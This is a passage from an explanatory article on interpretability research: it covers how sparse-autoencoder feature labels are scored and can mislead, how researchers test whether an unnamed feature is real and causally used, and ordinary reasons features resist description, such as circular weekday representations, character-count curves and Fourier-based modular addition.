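Ronge and colleagues present these cases as warnings, and the cases do not show how common such errors are. A different coffee feature in the same model correctly responded to coffee in German and Japanese text. The failures are still instructive because several have simple correct descriptions. Someone who found coffins among the coffee feature's examples might have imagined an unfamiliar concept that joins hot drinks and burial, when the two words just start with the same four letters.

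### Good scores from a network that has learned nothing

Even an accurate label may describe something the model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They also trained SAEs on versions of the same models with random parameters. A larger language model then described and scored 100 features from each SAE.

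In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The gap was smaller in larger models. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a control that replaced each token's input with new random noise every time the token appeared.

That control suggests why random networks do so well. If a word always enters the network in the same form, random parameters scramble it in much the same way each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. In simplified experiments, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks preserve structure already in their inputs and some evidence that they strengthen it, but did not settle which effect matters more.

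Some labels make these features sound much more sophisticated than they are. In one random network, one feature's label begins "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". The feature's three top examples all involved the token "Stark", in Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions.

Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained from random networks by measuring how widely a feature's activity spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, while features in random networks tended to keep firing on only one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

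In the random networks, the more widely a feature's activity spread, the worse its description tended to be. So even a network that has learned nothing can produce features that fire on varied text and resist description, and a feature with both traits doesn't necessarily represent an unfamiliar concept.

### What newer scores can catch

Many researchers now score descriptions with tests that are cheaper than simulation, the method Bills and colleagues used. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two of the best known, detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model reads the description and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The team estimated that using an open model to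 score 100,000 features would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation.

Using both tests can expose an error that one of them misses. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers, and its label is "the word bank". Fuzzing would give this label a high score because it picks out the right tokens. Detection would give it a lower score if the sample includes passages about money that contain "bank", where the feature does not fire. A label that identifies the right kind of passage but the wrong tokens would score higher on detection than on fuzzing.

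Both scores depend heavily on which examples go into the test. A common summary, the AUROC, is the chance that a random active example matches the label better than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. If a scorer made no mistakes in applying the constructed case's label, "apologies," the choice of examples would change the result as follows.

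| Active examples | Inactive examples | AUROC for "apologies" |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest | Random text | About 0.98 |
| The whole range of activation | Random text | About 0.65 |
| The whole range of activation | Apologies on which the feature is silent | 0.15 |

Paulo and colleagues drew their active test examples equally from each tenth of the activation range. They found that descriptions written from only the strongest examples were concise and specific but lost accuracy where activations were weaker. Descriptions written from the whole range were more accurate there, but some were too broad to be useful.

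Random inactive examples rarely expose an overly broad label, because few of them fit it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested scoring formulas on image networks by damaging correct labels and checking how often each score fell. When the researchers removed true instances from a label, the correlation on top-and-random samples fell in 83 to 95 percent of cases in two test settings. When they added false instances, it fell in only about half. AUROC had the same weakness, falling in 51 to 59 percent of cases after such additions. Correlation without this sampling fell in at least 99 percent of cases for both kinds of damage.

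*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines four measures, because a single measure often misleads. Clarity measures whether the feature activates on new text that a language model writes to fit the description. The description "apologies" would score low on clarity, since new apologies would almost never activate the feature. Responsiveness measures how the feature reacts to existing text that fits the description, and purity measures whether its high activations are limited to such text. Faithfulness measures whether steering the model with the feature produces output that fits the description.

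Discarding borderline texts could hide a concept that the nearest word almost captures. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which reuses the four measures, a language model rates how well each text matches the description as 0, 1 or 2, and the researchers discard the texts rated 1 before computing responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. This avoids arguments over borderline cases, but those cases may be the ones that show the word is not quite right.

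A newer variant of fuzzing tests the whole range of activation. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the scoring model sorts 50 documents into bands, from those where the feature is inactive to those where it is most active, so a label that fits only the top band will score badly.

Repeating a test can also change its result. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 2026) rescored the same features with different random examples, text collections, describing models and wordings. When they drew new examples from the same collection, almost none of the variation in simulation scores reflected stable differences between features. The share was 7 to 18 percent for detection and 16 to 35 percent for fuzzing, and they treat anything under 50 percent as poor. Average scores over many features barely moved, so a report of averages alone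 would not reveal the problem.

Fuzzing was also sensitive to the wording of a description, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. Yet Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing scores matched human ratings better than simulation or detection scores did. A test's scores can match human ratings across many descriptions and still be erratic for any one feature. A single fuzzing score is therefore weak evidence about whether an unusual feature resists description or whether its label is right.

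### Labels that fit the inputs and miss the output

All of these scores except faithfulness compare a label only with the text that goes into the model, a limit OpenAI acknowledged in its own method. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, that makes the model write words associated with reputation. The feature fires where such words are likely to come next, and those places have no other simple pattern in common. Its detection score was 0.6, barely better than guessing. A researcher who looked only at the inputs might mistake the feature for a concept without a name.

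Paulo and colleagues look for features like this by steering the model and having a language model describe how the output changes. They then measure how much more probability a scoring model assigns to that description after reading the steered text than after reading ordinary output. Very strong steering can force the same words every time, which makes any feature look easy to describe, so they compare features at equal strength. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, which suggests that some seemed obscure only because researchers were looking at their inputs.

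A description can also match the inputs that activate a neuron but not the neuron's effect on the output. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The capital of Canada is". They replaced the activations of chosen neurons in a layer with those from a prompt about another country, and checked whether the answer changed to match. On most tasks, except those involving numbers, replacing neurons chosen by their descriptions worked about as badly as replacing random ones. Replacing neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words worked much better. The layer therefore contained the information, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons carried it.

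Sometimes the inputs that activate a feature suggest one label, and the feature's effect on the output suggests another. Ronge and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 with a feature labeled "references to pigeons and airborne topics", which does activate on "Racing Pigeon". When they asked the steered model for an example of a bird, it named the American robin, not a pigeon.

### Checking a description

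Four checks would catch most of these errors. Each needs examples that weren't used to write the description, and several random draws, because a single draw can be misleading.

The first check is to sample the whole range of activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range to write the description, and separate articles to test it. If the label is wrong in the way "apologies" is, its accuracy will drop as activations weaken. In the constructed case, "apologies" would fit 19 of the 20 strongest firings but only 41 of the other 180. Mixing in sets of random text without telling the readers which they are also helps, because people find patterns in those too. Weak examples that look like the random text are more likely to be noise than signs of a hidden concept.

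The next check is to run the feature on other collections of text. If the label changes with each collection, as it did for BERT's neuron 221, the original label described the collection more than the feature. A feature that never fires on a collection is harder to interpret, because it may be specialized. In one large SAE that Paulo and colleagues studied, 15 percent of features never fired in ten million tokens of web text, but only 1 percent never fired on text closer to the training data.

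The third check tests the feature on near misses. These should include text that fits the label but differs from the strongest examples, and text that resembles those examples but does not fit the label. For the label "references to coffee", these could be "espresso" and "coffin". A feature that fires on "coffin" but not on "espresso" is probably responding to spelling. If a feature labelled "apologies" does not fire on nearly all newly written apologies, the label is too broad. Researchers can also collect near misses automatically. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses passages on which the feature does not fire but another feature with a similar direction does.

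A final check is to train an SAE on a copy of the model with random parameters, then describe and score its features in the same way. If the feature under study scores no better than these and fires on only one or a few tokens, its label may be accurate but isn't evidence that the model learned a concept. If the feature fires on varied text and scores poorly, the comparison shows how often a random network produces features that look just as mysterious.

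When a label fails, the next step is to write a better one and test it. Replacing "references to coffee" with "the token coff" explains that feature. For the feature labeled "apologies", the next label might be "taking back something already said or done". If that fits most of the 200 firings, and newly written examples make the feature fire, the feature tracks a concept people already understood but had no word for. But "apologies" would also have failed if the feature had mixed several familiar concepts, so a wrong label alone is not evidence of an alien concept.

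## Showing that an unnamed feature is real and that the model uses it

Even when every label for a feature has failed, researchers can check whether the feature is just an artifact of the tool that found it, and whether the model uses it. Pierucci and colleagues propose a way to do this without knowing what the feature means. Researchers first locate the feature with a repeatable procedure, then find it again in new data and with a second method. Next, they intervene on it and compare the effect with matched controls. Finally, they repeat the test on fresh data with a protocol fixed in advance.

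Pierucci and colleagues call this proposal an abstract framework. Their example features are hypothetical, and they report no confirmed case. The evidence on how well the checks work comes from other research, nearly all of it on features with familiar meanings.

### Finding the feature again

Other researchers can find the same SAE feature if they know the model, the layer, the SAE and the feature's number. But the number refers to a part of the SAE, and that part may not correspond to any unit of the model. A feature is less likely to be an artifact of the SAE if a second method also finds it.

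Even a tiny change in method can make a feature disappear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs one to one, making the total similarity as high as possible. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder weights and by decoder weights, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

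By this rule, two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. Two smaller SAEs trained on a small Pythia model shared 42 percent. Across nine SAEs trained on that Pythia model, about 35 percent of features still appeared in only one. Some of these were easy to describe, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So when a feature appears in only one SAE, that is not a sign that it represents something unfamiliar.

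Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) found more agreement. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and, for each feature in an SAE, counted how many of the other 95 had a close match. On average, about 75 percent of them did, but most features recurred in either nearly all or almost none. The overlap may be higher partly because the model and SAEs were smaller, since Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap when either was smaller.

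The unstable features, which almost never recurred, tended to track word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to allow for how rarely they fired. Yet the unstable features of different SAEs lay in largely the same region of activation space, which suggests that each SAE had divided a shared structure in its own way.

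This could easily produce a feature that nobody can name. Suppose a model arranges the months around a circle, and one SAE cuts the circle so that a feature covers late March and part of April. An SAE trained with another seed cuts it elsewhere. The feature has no sensible description and does not recur, but researchers should study the circle, which does recur. If an unnamed feature disappears when the seed changes, it is worth checking whether a group of features covering the same region comes back.

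A feature that recurs across seeds is not an accident of one training run, but the language model may still not have learned it. Comparing the model with a random network tests whether it did. Recurrence across different language models helps show whether the feature tracks a natural category.

### Features that track the input but change nothing

A feature can be easy to find again and still have no effect. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained very small language models on artificial languages. They had written the rules, so they knew what each model needed to track. One language consisted of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, such as "plus 3 4". To finish such an expression, a model has to track how many terms are still missing. More than 99 percent of the expressions the model produced were valid.

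An SAE trained on this model had a feature that fired exactly when one term was missing. The team fixed the feature at zero, at its largest value and at the negative of that value while the model completed unfinished expressions. In the examples they report, the model still wrote the right number of terms every time, whether that was 1, 2, 4 or 8. The model must have been keeping count somehow, so the feature probably reflected the count but was not what the next layer used. In another model, trained on a simple English grammar, a feature for adjectives also had no visible effect at any value they tried.

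These were toy models, and Menon and colleagues warn that natural language may bring further complications. In larger models, many simple features do affect the output. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that fire on one word and its variants, because the expected effect of removing such a feature is clear in advance. Removing these features significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of the 208 layers they tested, across several models and SAEs.

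The effect also depended on the type of SAE. With one family of SAEs, the word returned to near its original rank among the model's predictions 96 to 98 percent of the time, which suggests that other parts of the model made up for the loss. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the information. Researchers may also have measured the wrong outcome, which is more likely when nobody knows what the feature is for.

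Pierucci and colleagues point out that the outcome need not make sense to people. One of their examples is whether the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a". If Z is the strength of the feature and Y is the outcome, steering tests whether

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)).

Here "do" means that the researchers set the feature's strength themselves rather than waiting for texts in which it happens to be high. The inequality holds if raising the strength from z by δ changes how likely the outcome is.

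### What each control rules out

Pushing a model's activations far enough in almost any direction changes what it writes. Pushing equally far in random directions shows how much of an effect comes from the push alone. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that a random direction moved the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another, while the direction under study moved it 18 to 34 points relative to the random one. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that some models drifted toward English under random pushes alone. Several random directions are needed because their effects may differ.

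"Equal size" needs a definition that works across layers and models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, scale every direction to length 1 and then add it at a chosen fraction c of the activation's own length:

h′ = h + c‖h‖d.

Here h is the original activation, ‖h‖ is its length and d is the scaled direction. Without this step, the same nominal strength moved activations by 12 to 27 percent of their length, depending on the model. This variation, together with other uncontrolled choices, made larger models look easier to steer when there was no clear trend with size.

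Wu, Zhao and Chen also require a contrasting direction, such as "Tokyo" for "Paris", to reverse the effect. An unnamed feature has no obvious contrast, but researchers can subtract it and see whether the outcome moves the other way. They can also use other features from the same SAE as controls. This is a harder test than using random directions, because many random directions point mostly where real activations hardly vary.

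Ablation requires choosing a value to replace the feature's activation. Zero is a natural choice for an SAE feature that is inactive on most tokens. But if the activation along some direction normally stays between 4 and 6, setting it to zero puts the model in a state it doesn't normally enter, and any damage may come from that. A better replacement would be the direction's average value, or its value on a similar prompt without the feature's apparent trigger. Researchers should also compare each altered run with an unaltered run on the same prompt.

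Fluency checks rule out the possibility that the outcome changed only because the text became incoherent. In experiments by Wu, Zhao and Chen, the effect of steering rose with strength, peaked and then fell as the output degraded. Menon and colleagues had a similar problem after they changed SAE training to reward features with predictable effects. The new adjective feature shifted the mix of parts of speech, but the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply as soon as it did. One simple check is to measure how probable the steered text is under an unaltered model, and to compare the feature with random directions only at strengths that leave the text about equally fluent.

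### A constructed test

Suppose that in early experiments, steering with an unnamed feature seems to make a model start its replies with a condition, such as "If" or "Unless". Before testing this on 200 new prompts, the researchers write down the layer, the strength, the outcome and the controls. The model always picks its most probable token, so without steering it gives the same reply to a prompt every time. Steering with the feature changes whether the reply starts with a condition for 62 of the 200 prompts. Steering with a random direction of equal size does so for an average of 9 prompts, across 99 such directions.

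The difference is 26.5 percentage points, and the margin of error on the 31 percent is only about 6 points either way. But the average of 9 prompts does not show how much the random directions varied. If the most that any of them changed was 21 prompts, the feature clearly stands out, because a direction no different from the others would have had a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. If instead 12 random directions changed 70 prompts each and the other 87 changed almost none, the average could still be 9, but the feature would rank thirteenth.

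Pierucci and colleagues suggest summarizing such results with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if the feature has an effect of its own, divided by their probability if only context and general disruption affect the output. Its value depends heavily on how one models disruption. If one assumes that every random direction has a 4.5 percent chance of changing each prompt, and that the feature's own rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the Bayes factor is about 10³¹. It would be the same in the case where 12 random directions have a larger effect than the feature, because the calculation uses only the average of the random directions.

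If the best random direction changed 21 prompts and the text stayed fluent, the test would show that the feature's direction affects this outcome far more than a random push of the same size usually does. It would not show that the model relies on the feature when nobody interferes. To test that, the researchers would need to find prompts where the feature activates without intervention and the reply starts with a condition, then reset the feature to its baseline and see whether the condition disappears.

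The test also would not show what the feature means. A feature for legal caution might give the same count of 62, and so might a mixture of three familiar concepts, only one of which produces conditions. The feature also left the outcome unchanged on 138 prompts, so its main role may be something the researchers did not measure.

Fresh prompts matter because researchers usually run such a test after looking at many features. If they tried 1,000 features that did nothing special, about ten would beat all 99 random directions by luck. Wu, Zhao and Chen measured how well the most selective neurons separated one concept from others. In a representative model, the separation was about 6 standard deviations on the data used to choose the neurons, but only about 2 on new data.

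### Effects through a pathway that the model does not normally use

An intervention can pass all these controls and still give a misleading result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value from a different input. The paper describes a toy network that takes a number x and computes three hidden values, a = x, b = 0 and c = x. Its output is 2b + c, which equals x. Changing a has no effect on the output. Changing b would affect it, but b is zero for every input, so only c carries x to the output.

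Patching the direction that points equally along a and b from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used a difference in a, which the network ignores, to switch on b, which is never active in a normal run, so the direction only appears to store the input.

Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in the small version of GPT-2. When a prompt says that Mary and John went to a store and stops just before naming the person John gave milk to, the model correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier research had found that one feed-forward layer contributed little to this task. The team searched that layer for a direction that, when patched, would make the model favor the wrong name. Patching the best direction removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for the right name, although patching the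 whole layer did not reduce that preference at all. When they left out the part of the direction that later computation ignores, the effect fell to 13.5 percent.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They show that the same test would reject c in the toy network, even though c plainly carries the input. When the ignored part of c is left out, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patch flipped only 4.2 percent of the model's predictions. In another experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on that same pair.

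The reply shows that the test can reject a faithful direction, and that the GPT-2 example is less striking than it first appears. Makelov and colleagues had already defended counting partial shifts, because several components may share a task and three such shifts together could flip a prediction. They had also conceded that the distinction between the directions in the toy network is artificial, because a different choice of axes swaps the two. Still, if part of a layer has a large effect and the whole layer has almost none, the intervention may not show how the model normally works.

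In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions often push activations outside the range that occurs in normal runs. This shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but the results are misleading if it activates a normally inactive pathway.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions depended on the pathways. Two common measures of how far an intervention had moved the activations from normal ones were poor at identifying these interventions, and did worse than guessing on one task. A better test reruns the model with each later neuron held within its normal range and measures how much of the effect disappears. This test worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range,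 but was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions showed signs of such a pathway. In an unmodified Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, about 30 percent did on one grammar task when the researchers deliberately kept the search away from the model's main signal. Searches that adjust a direction until it has the desired effect are especially likely to find hidden pathways, so it is safer to locate an unnamed feature another way, such as with an SAE, and use interventions only to test it.

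### What to record while the meaning is unknown

Pierucci and colleagues list measurements that need no interpretation, such as a feature's neighbors and geometry. The table shows what a record of the feature in the constructed test might contain.

| What to record | How to find it | Constructed entry |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Model, layer, and SAE or direction | Layer 20, feature 8,141 |
| Recurrence | SAEs with other seeds and of another type | Close match in 7 of 8 other seeds, and in one SAE of another type |
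| Triggering inputs | Samples from the whole range of activation, in several text collections | Recipes, contracts and game rules, but only some passages of each |
| Neighbors | Features with similar directions, and features that fire at the same time | Closest to features for exceptions and for deadlines |
| Geometry | Whether related activations form a line, a circle or something else | A curve, along which the feature covers one stretch |
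| Downstream effects | Steering and ablation with matched controls | More replies that start with a condition |

Geometry can reveal relations between features that no list of examples would show. Researchers can test whether a feature keeps the same neighbors from one layer to the next, or whether moving along a curve changes the output in a steady sequence. They can also test whether an operation on two features reliably gives a third, much as arithmetic on word embeddings can lead from "king" to "queen". Any such rule needs to hold on examples that were not used to find it. Which features count as neighbors depends on the distance measure, so the record should include it.

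A record like this makes later descriptions easier to test. If someone proposes that the feature tracks "steps that depend on an earlier step", that description should explain why the feature fires on only some passages of a recipe, why it lies close to features for exceptions and deadlines, and why adding it puts conditions in the model's replies. A description that fits the recipes but not the effect on replies is incomplete at best.

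## Ordinary reasons why a feature resists description

A feature can recur across SAEs, affect the model's output and still have an ordinary meaning that nobody has found. Several features and whole networks looked like noise until someone worked out what they did. The table lists six explanations to rule out before calling a feature alien, and more than one may apply to the same feature.

| Explanation | Typical sign | Test |
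|---|---|---|
| Several concepts share one unit | The examples fall into groups, and each group is easy to describe | Look for a separate direction for each group |
| The unit is a fragment of a larger structure | Features with similar directions cover neighboring ranges | Study the whole group of features together |
| The concept is mathematical | Activity looks scattered, but the model does the task well | Reorder or transform the inputs to suit the task |
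| The feature does bookkeeping | It is active on much of the text, whatever the subject | Compare it with position, or swap it between two items in the text |
| Its meaning lies in its effect on the output | The examples have little in common except what comes next | Steer, ablate and measure the model's confidence |
| The describing model was too weak or saw the wrong examples | Many features get the same vague description | Write texts that vary one property at a time |

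### Several concepts in one unit

When a feature fires on legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script, researchers can start by searching the same layer for directions that fire on only one of the three. If such directions exist and together predict when the feature is active, the feature is probably a mixture of them. A single shared concept becomes more plausible if removing the feature changes the output in the same way for all three groups.

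*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposed a statistical test for features that take up more than one dimension. A feature is reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts, a and b, that either vary independently or are never active together. Independence means that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), where p is the probability of each value or combination. The paper's example of independent parts is the latitude and longitude of places. Different breeds of dog are an example of parts that are never active together. Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the team measured how close each feature came. A feature that is far from meeting either condition is irreducible, and describing its parts one at a time will miss what it represents.

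### Weekdays on a circle

Engels and colleagues used this test to search for larger structures in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE features with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In both models, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group, and the months did the same in another. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

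No single direction can capture a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, a direction pointing at Wednesday gives 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, −0.22 for Monday and Friday, and −0.90 for Saturday and Sunday. Someone who studied only that direction would find a strange ranking of the days and could not tell Tuesday from Thursday. A second direction at right angles to the first separates them.

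The team tested whether models use the circle by asking them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. GPT-2 has the circle too but got only 8 of the 49 questions right, so finding such a structure does not show that a model can calculate with it.

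People can also read too much into the circle. If it is continuous, the points between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, and Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved the activation toward Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B and found that clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

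When the team steered the model by moving the activation up to halfway to the next day, the hour it predicted for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days also did not fill the gap between them, because they moved activations toward the center of the circle rather than around it. In web text, the activations formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift that each context gave to all seven days.

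Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents the weekdays as seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. The model is probably rarely in a state midway between Monday and Tuesday, so that midpoint is a poor candidate for an unnamed concept. But weekdays are already separate categories, and the team leaves open whether continuous concepts such as color behave differently.

### A curve that counts characters

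Character counts seem to form a continuous structure. Many documents, such as court rulings and old emails, break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model needs the number of characters in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. People can see when a line is full, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens, without character counts.

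In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, tracks its position in a line of text. They found ten features in its early layers that are each active over a range of positions. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters after the last line break, and another from about 45 to 65. These ranges are easy to state but hard to notice, because the texts that activate such a feature can be about anything and someone reading a few excerpts is unlikely to count the characters.

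The team then averaged the model's activations separately for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variation. The ten features were spaced along this curve, and the two or three active at any time gave a good estimate of the position on it. So the ten features together represented one quantity, the number of characters so far.

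The curve is practical because it bends through several dimensions, which keeps neighboring counts distinct without the enormous activations that the largest counts would need on a straight line. It also makes the current count easier to compare with the line width. Some attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, with a small offset, with a similar curve for the line width. The match is then strongest when the line is nearly full.

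Two interventions support this account. When the researchers removed the six dimensions, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they also replaced the part of the activation that held the count with its average for other counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The account also led to a prediction about unusual text. The string "@@" marks positions in listings of changes to computer code, and the counting heads sometimes read from it as if it were the start of a line. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, it disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect mostly looked like code or separators.

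Without the curve, the features would have given only a collection of small facts about line position. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complexity of describing a model in such pieces a "complexity tax". A group of features whose meanings seem separate and slightly arbitrary may therefore need a single description of what varies across the group.

### Addition as rotation

Sometimes the right description is mathematical, and no collection of example texts is likely to suggest it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113. This is arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network first memorized the 30 percent of possible pairs it was trained on and got most others wrong. It took about 10,000 passes through the data to learn to add pairs it had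 not seen.

A feature can be hard to describe from the inputs that activate it. For example, a unit might respond to a number n with strength cos(2π × 42n/113). Among the numbers below 50, its response is above 0.9 for 0, 8, 16, 19, 27, 35 and 43. These numbers have no obvious property in common, and a language model asked to describe the list would probably invent one. The formula describes the unit exactly, as a wave that repeats 42 times as n goes from 0 to 113.

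Nanda and colleagues found such waves by applying a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the network made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network adds a and b in three steps.

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle, so that a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b becomes cos(wb) and sin(wb).
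2. It combines the two points using identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)) and adds the scores for the five frequencies.

The first two steps are equivalent to rotating around the circle by a and then by b. The third picks out the right answer because only that answer gives every cosine its maximum value of 1. If the five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5. An answer that is off by 1 scores about −2.0 because four of its five cosines are negative. An answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4 because three of the waves nearly repeat after 8 steps, while the other two lower the total. Using several frequencies therefore separates the correct answer from wrong answers that would score almost as high with only one.

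The team had strong evidence that the network works this way. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in activity. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss (a measure of prediction error) by 70 percent.

Earlier researchers reported that similar networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime used all the frequencies, which suggested a messier method. Nguyen (2026, *The Discrete-Log Clock*) traced this to the order in which they had listed the numbers. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For example, 27 is 3³ and 9 is 3², and their product is 17 modulo 113, which is 3⁵. Listing the numbers by exponent therefore turns multiplication into addition.

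When Nguyen analyzed one trained network with the numbers in their usual order, none of its 512 neurons had most of its activity at a single frequency. After Nguyen reordered the numbers by exponent, without changing the network, 496 did, by a threshold of 85 percent. These results come from the network's weights and activations, not from ablations like those of Nanda and colleagues, so they are better evidence of what the neurons encode than of how much each step matters.

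Two networks may also learn different methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that different training settings led to different circuits for the same addition task. A formula found in one network is therefore a good hypothesis for another, but it still needs testing there.

### Features that keep track of the text

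Some features have no subject matter because they help the model keep track of where it is in a text or which things belong together. Many of these are active on a large share of tokens. A describing model given examples of them firing on recipes, news and poetry will find no common topic. Researchers have sometimes suspected that such features are accidents of SAE training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported that the most active features in a small GPT-2 model often had a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction, which looked uninterpretable. It attributed these partners to a failure of optimization.

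Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training caused these features. They studied features that were active on more than 10 percent of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. When they removed the directions of these features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, it learned almost no features of this kind. Removing the directions of an equal number of less active features did not have this effect, so the more active features reflect something in the model's own activations. The opposite partners exist because an SAE feature's strength cannot be negative, so the SAE needs two features to cover both halves of a line.

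Some of these features track position. Sun and colleagues found them by measuring how closely each feature's direction followed the distance from the last period, the last new line or the start of the text. The features that seemed to track distance from the last new line did not respond to extra line breaks that the researchers inserted within a paragraph, so "distance from the start of the paragraph" was a better description.

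Other features seem to stand for whatever the current text is about. One pair of opposite features distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. No single topic covers all four, so a researcher could easily suspect that the pair represents an exotic concept that does.

Sun and colleagues steered the model toward one feature of each pair, then had a language model judge which of the two topics the continuation resembled. For the pairs where steering worked best, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5 percent of cases when it compared the continuation with examples from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when the examples came from other texts. This suggests that the features work like temporary labels that the model attaches to new content in each text. The team concedes that it is hard to rule out a general property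 that people cannot interpret.

Temporary labels could be even emptier than this. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that a vector may encode information by reference instead of by value. To answer questions about "The cook has the lamp and the pilot has the map", a model must remember who has what. One way is to add the same tag to the activations for "cook" and "lamp", and a different tag to those for "pilot" and "map". Wattenberg and Viégas cite work by Feng and Steinhardt that found something like this in language models. In their notation, two activations t₁ and t₂ belong together if

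At₁ ≈ At₂,

where the matrix A picks out the part of an activation that holds the tag.

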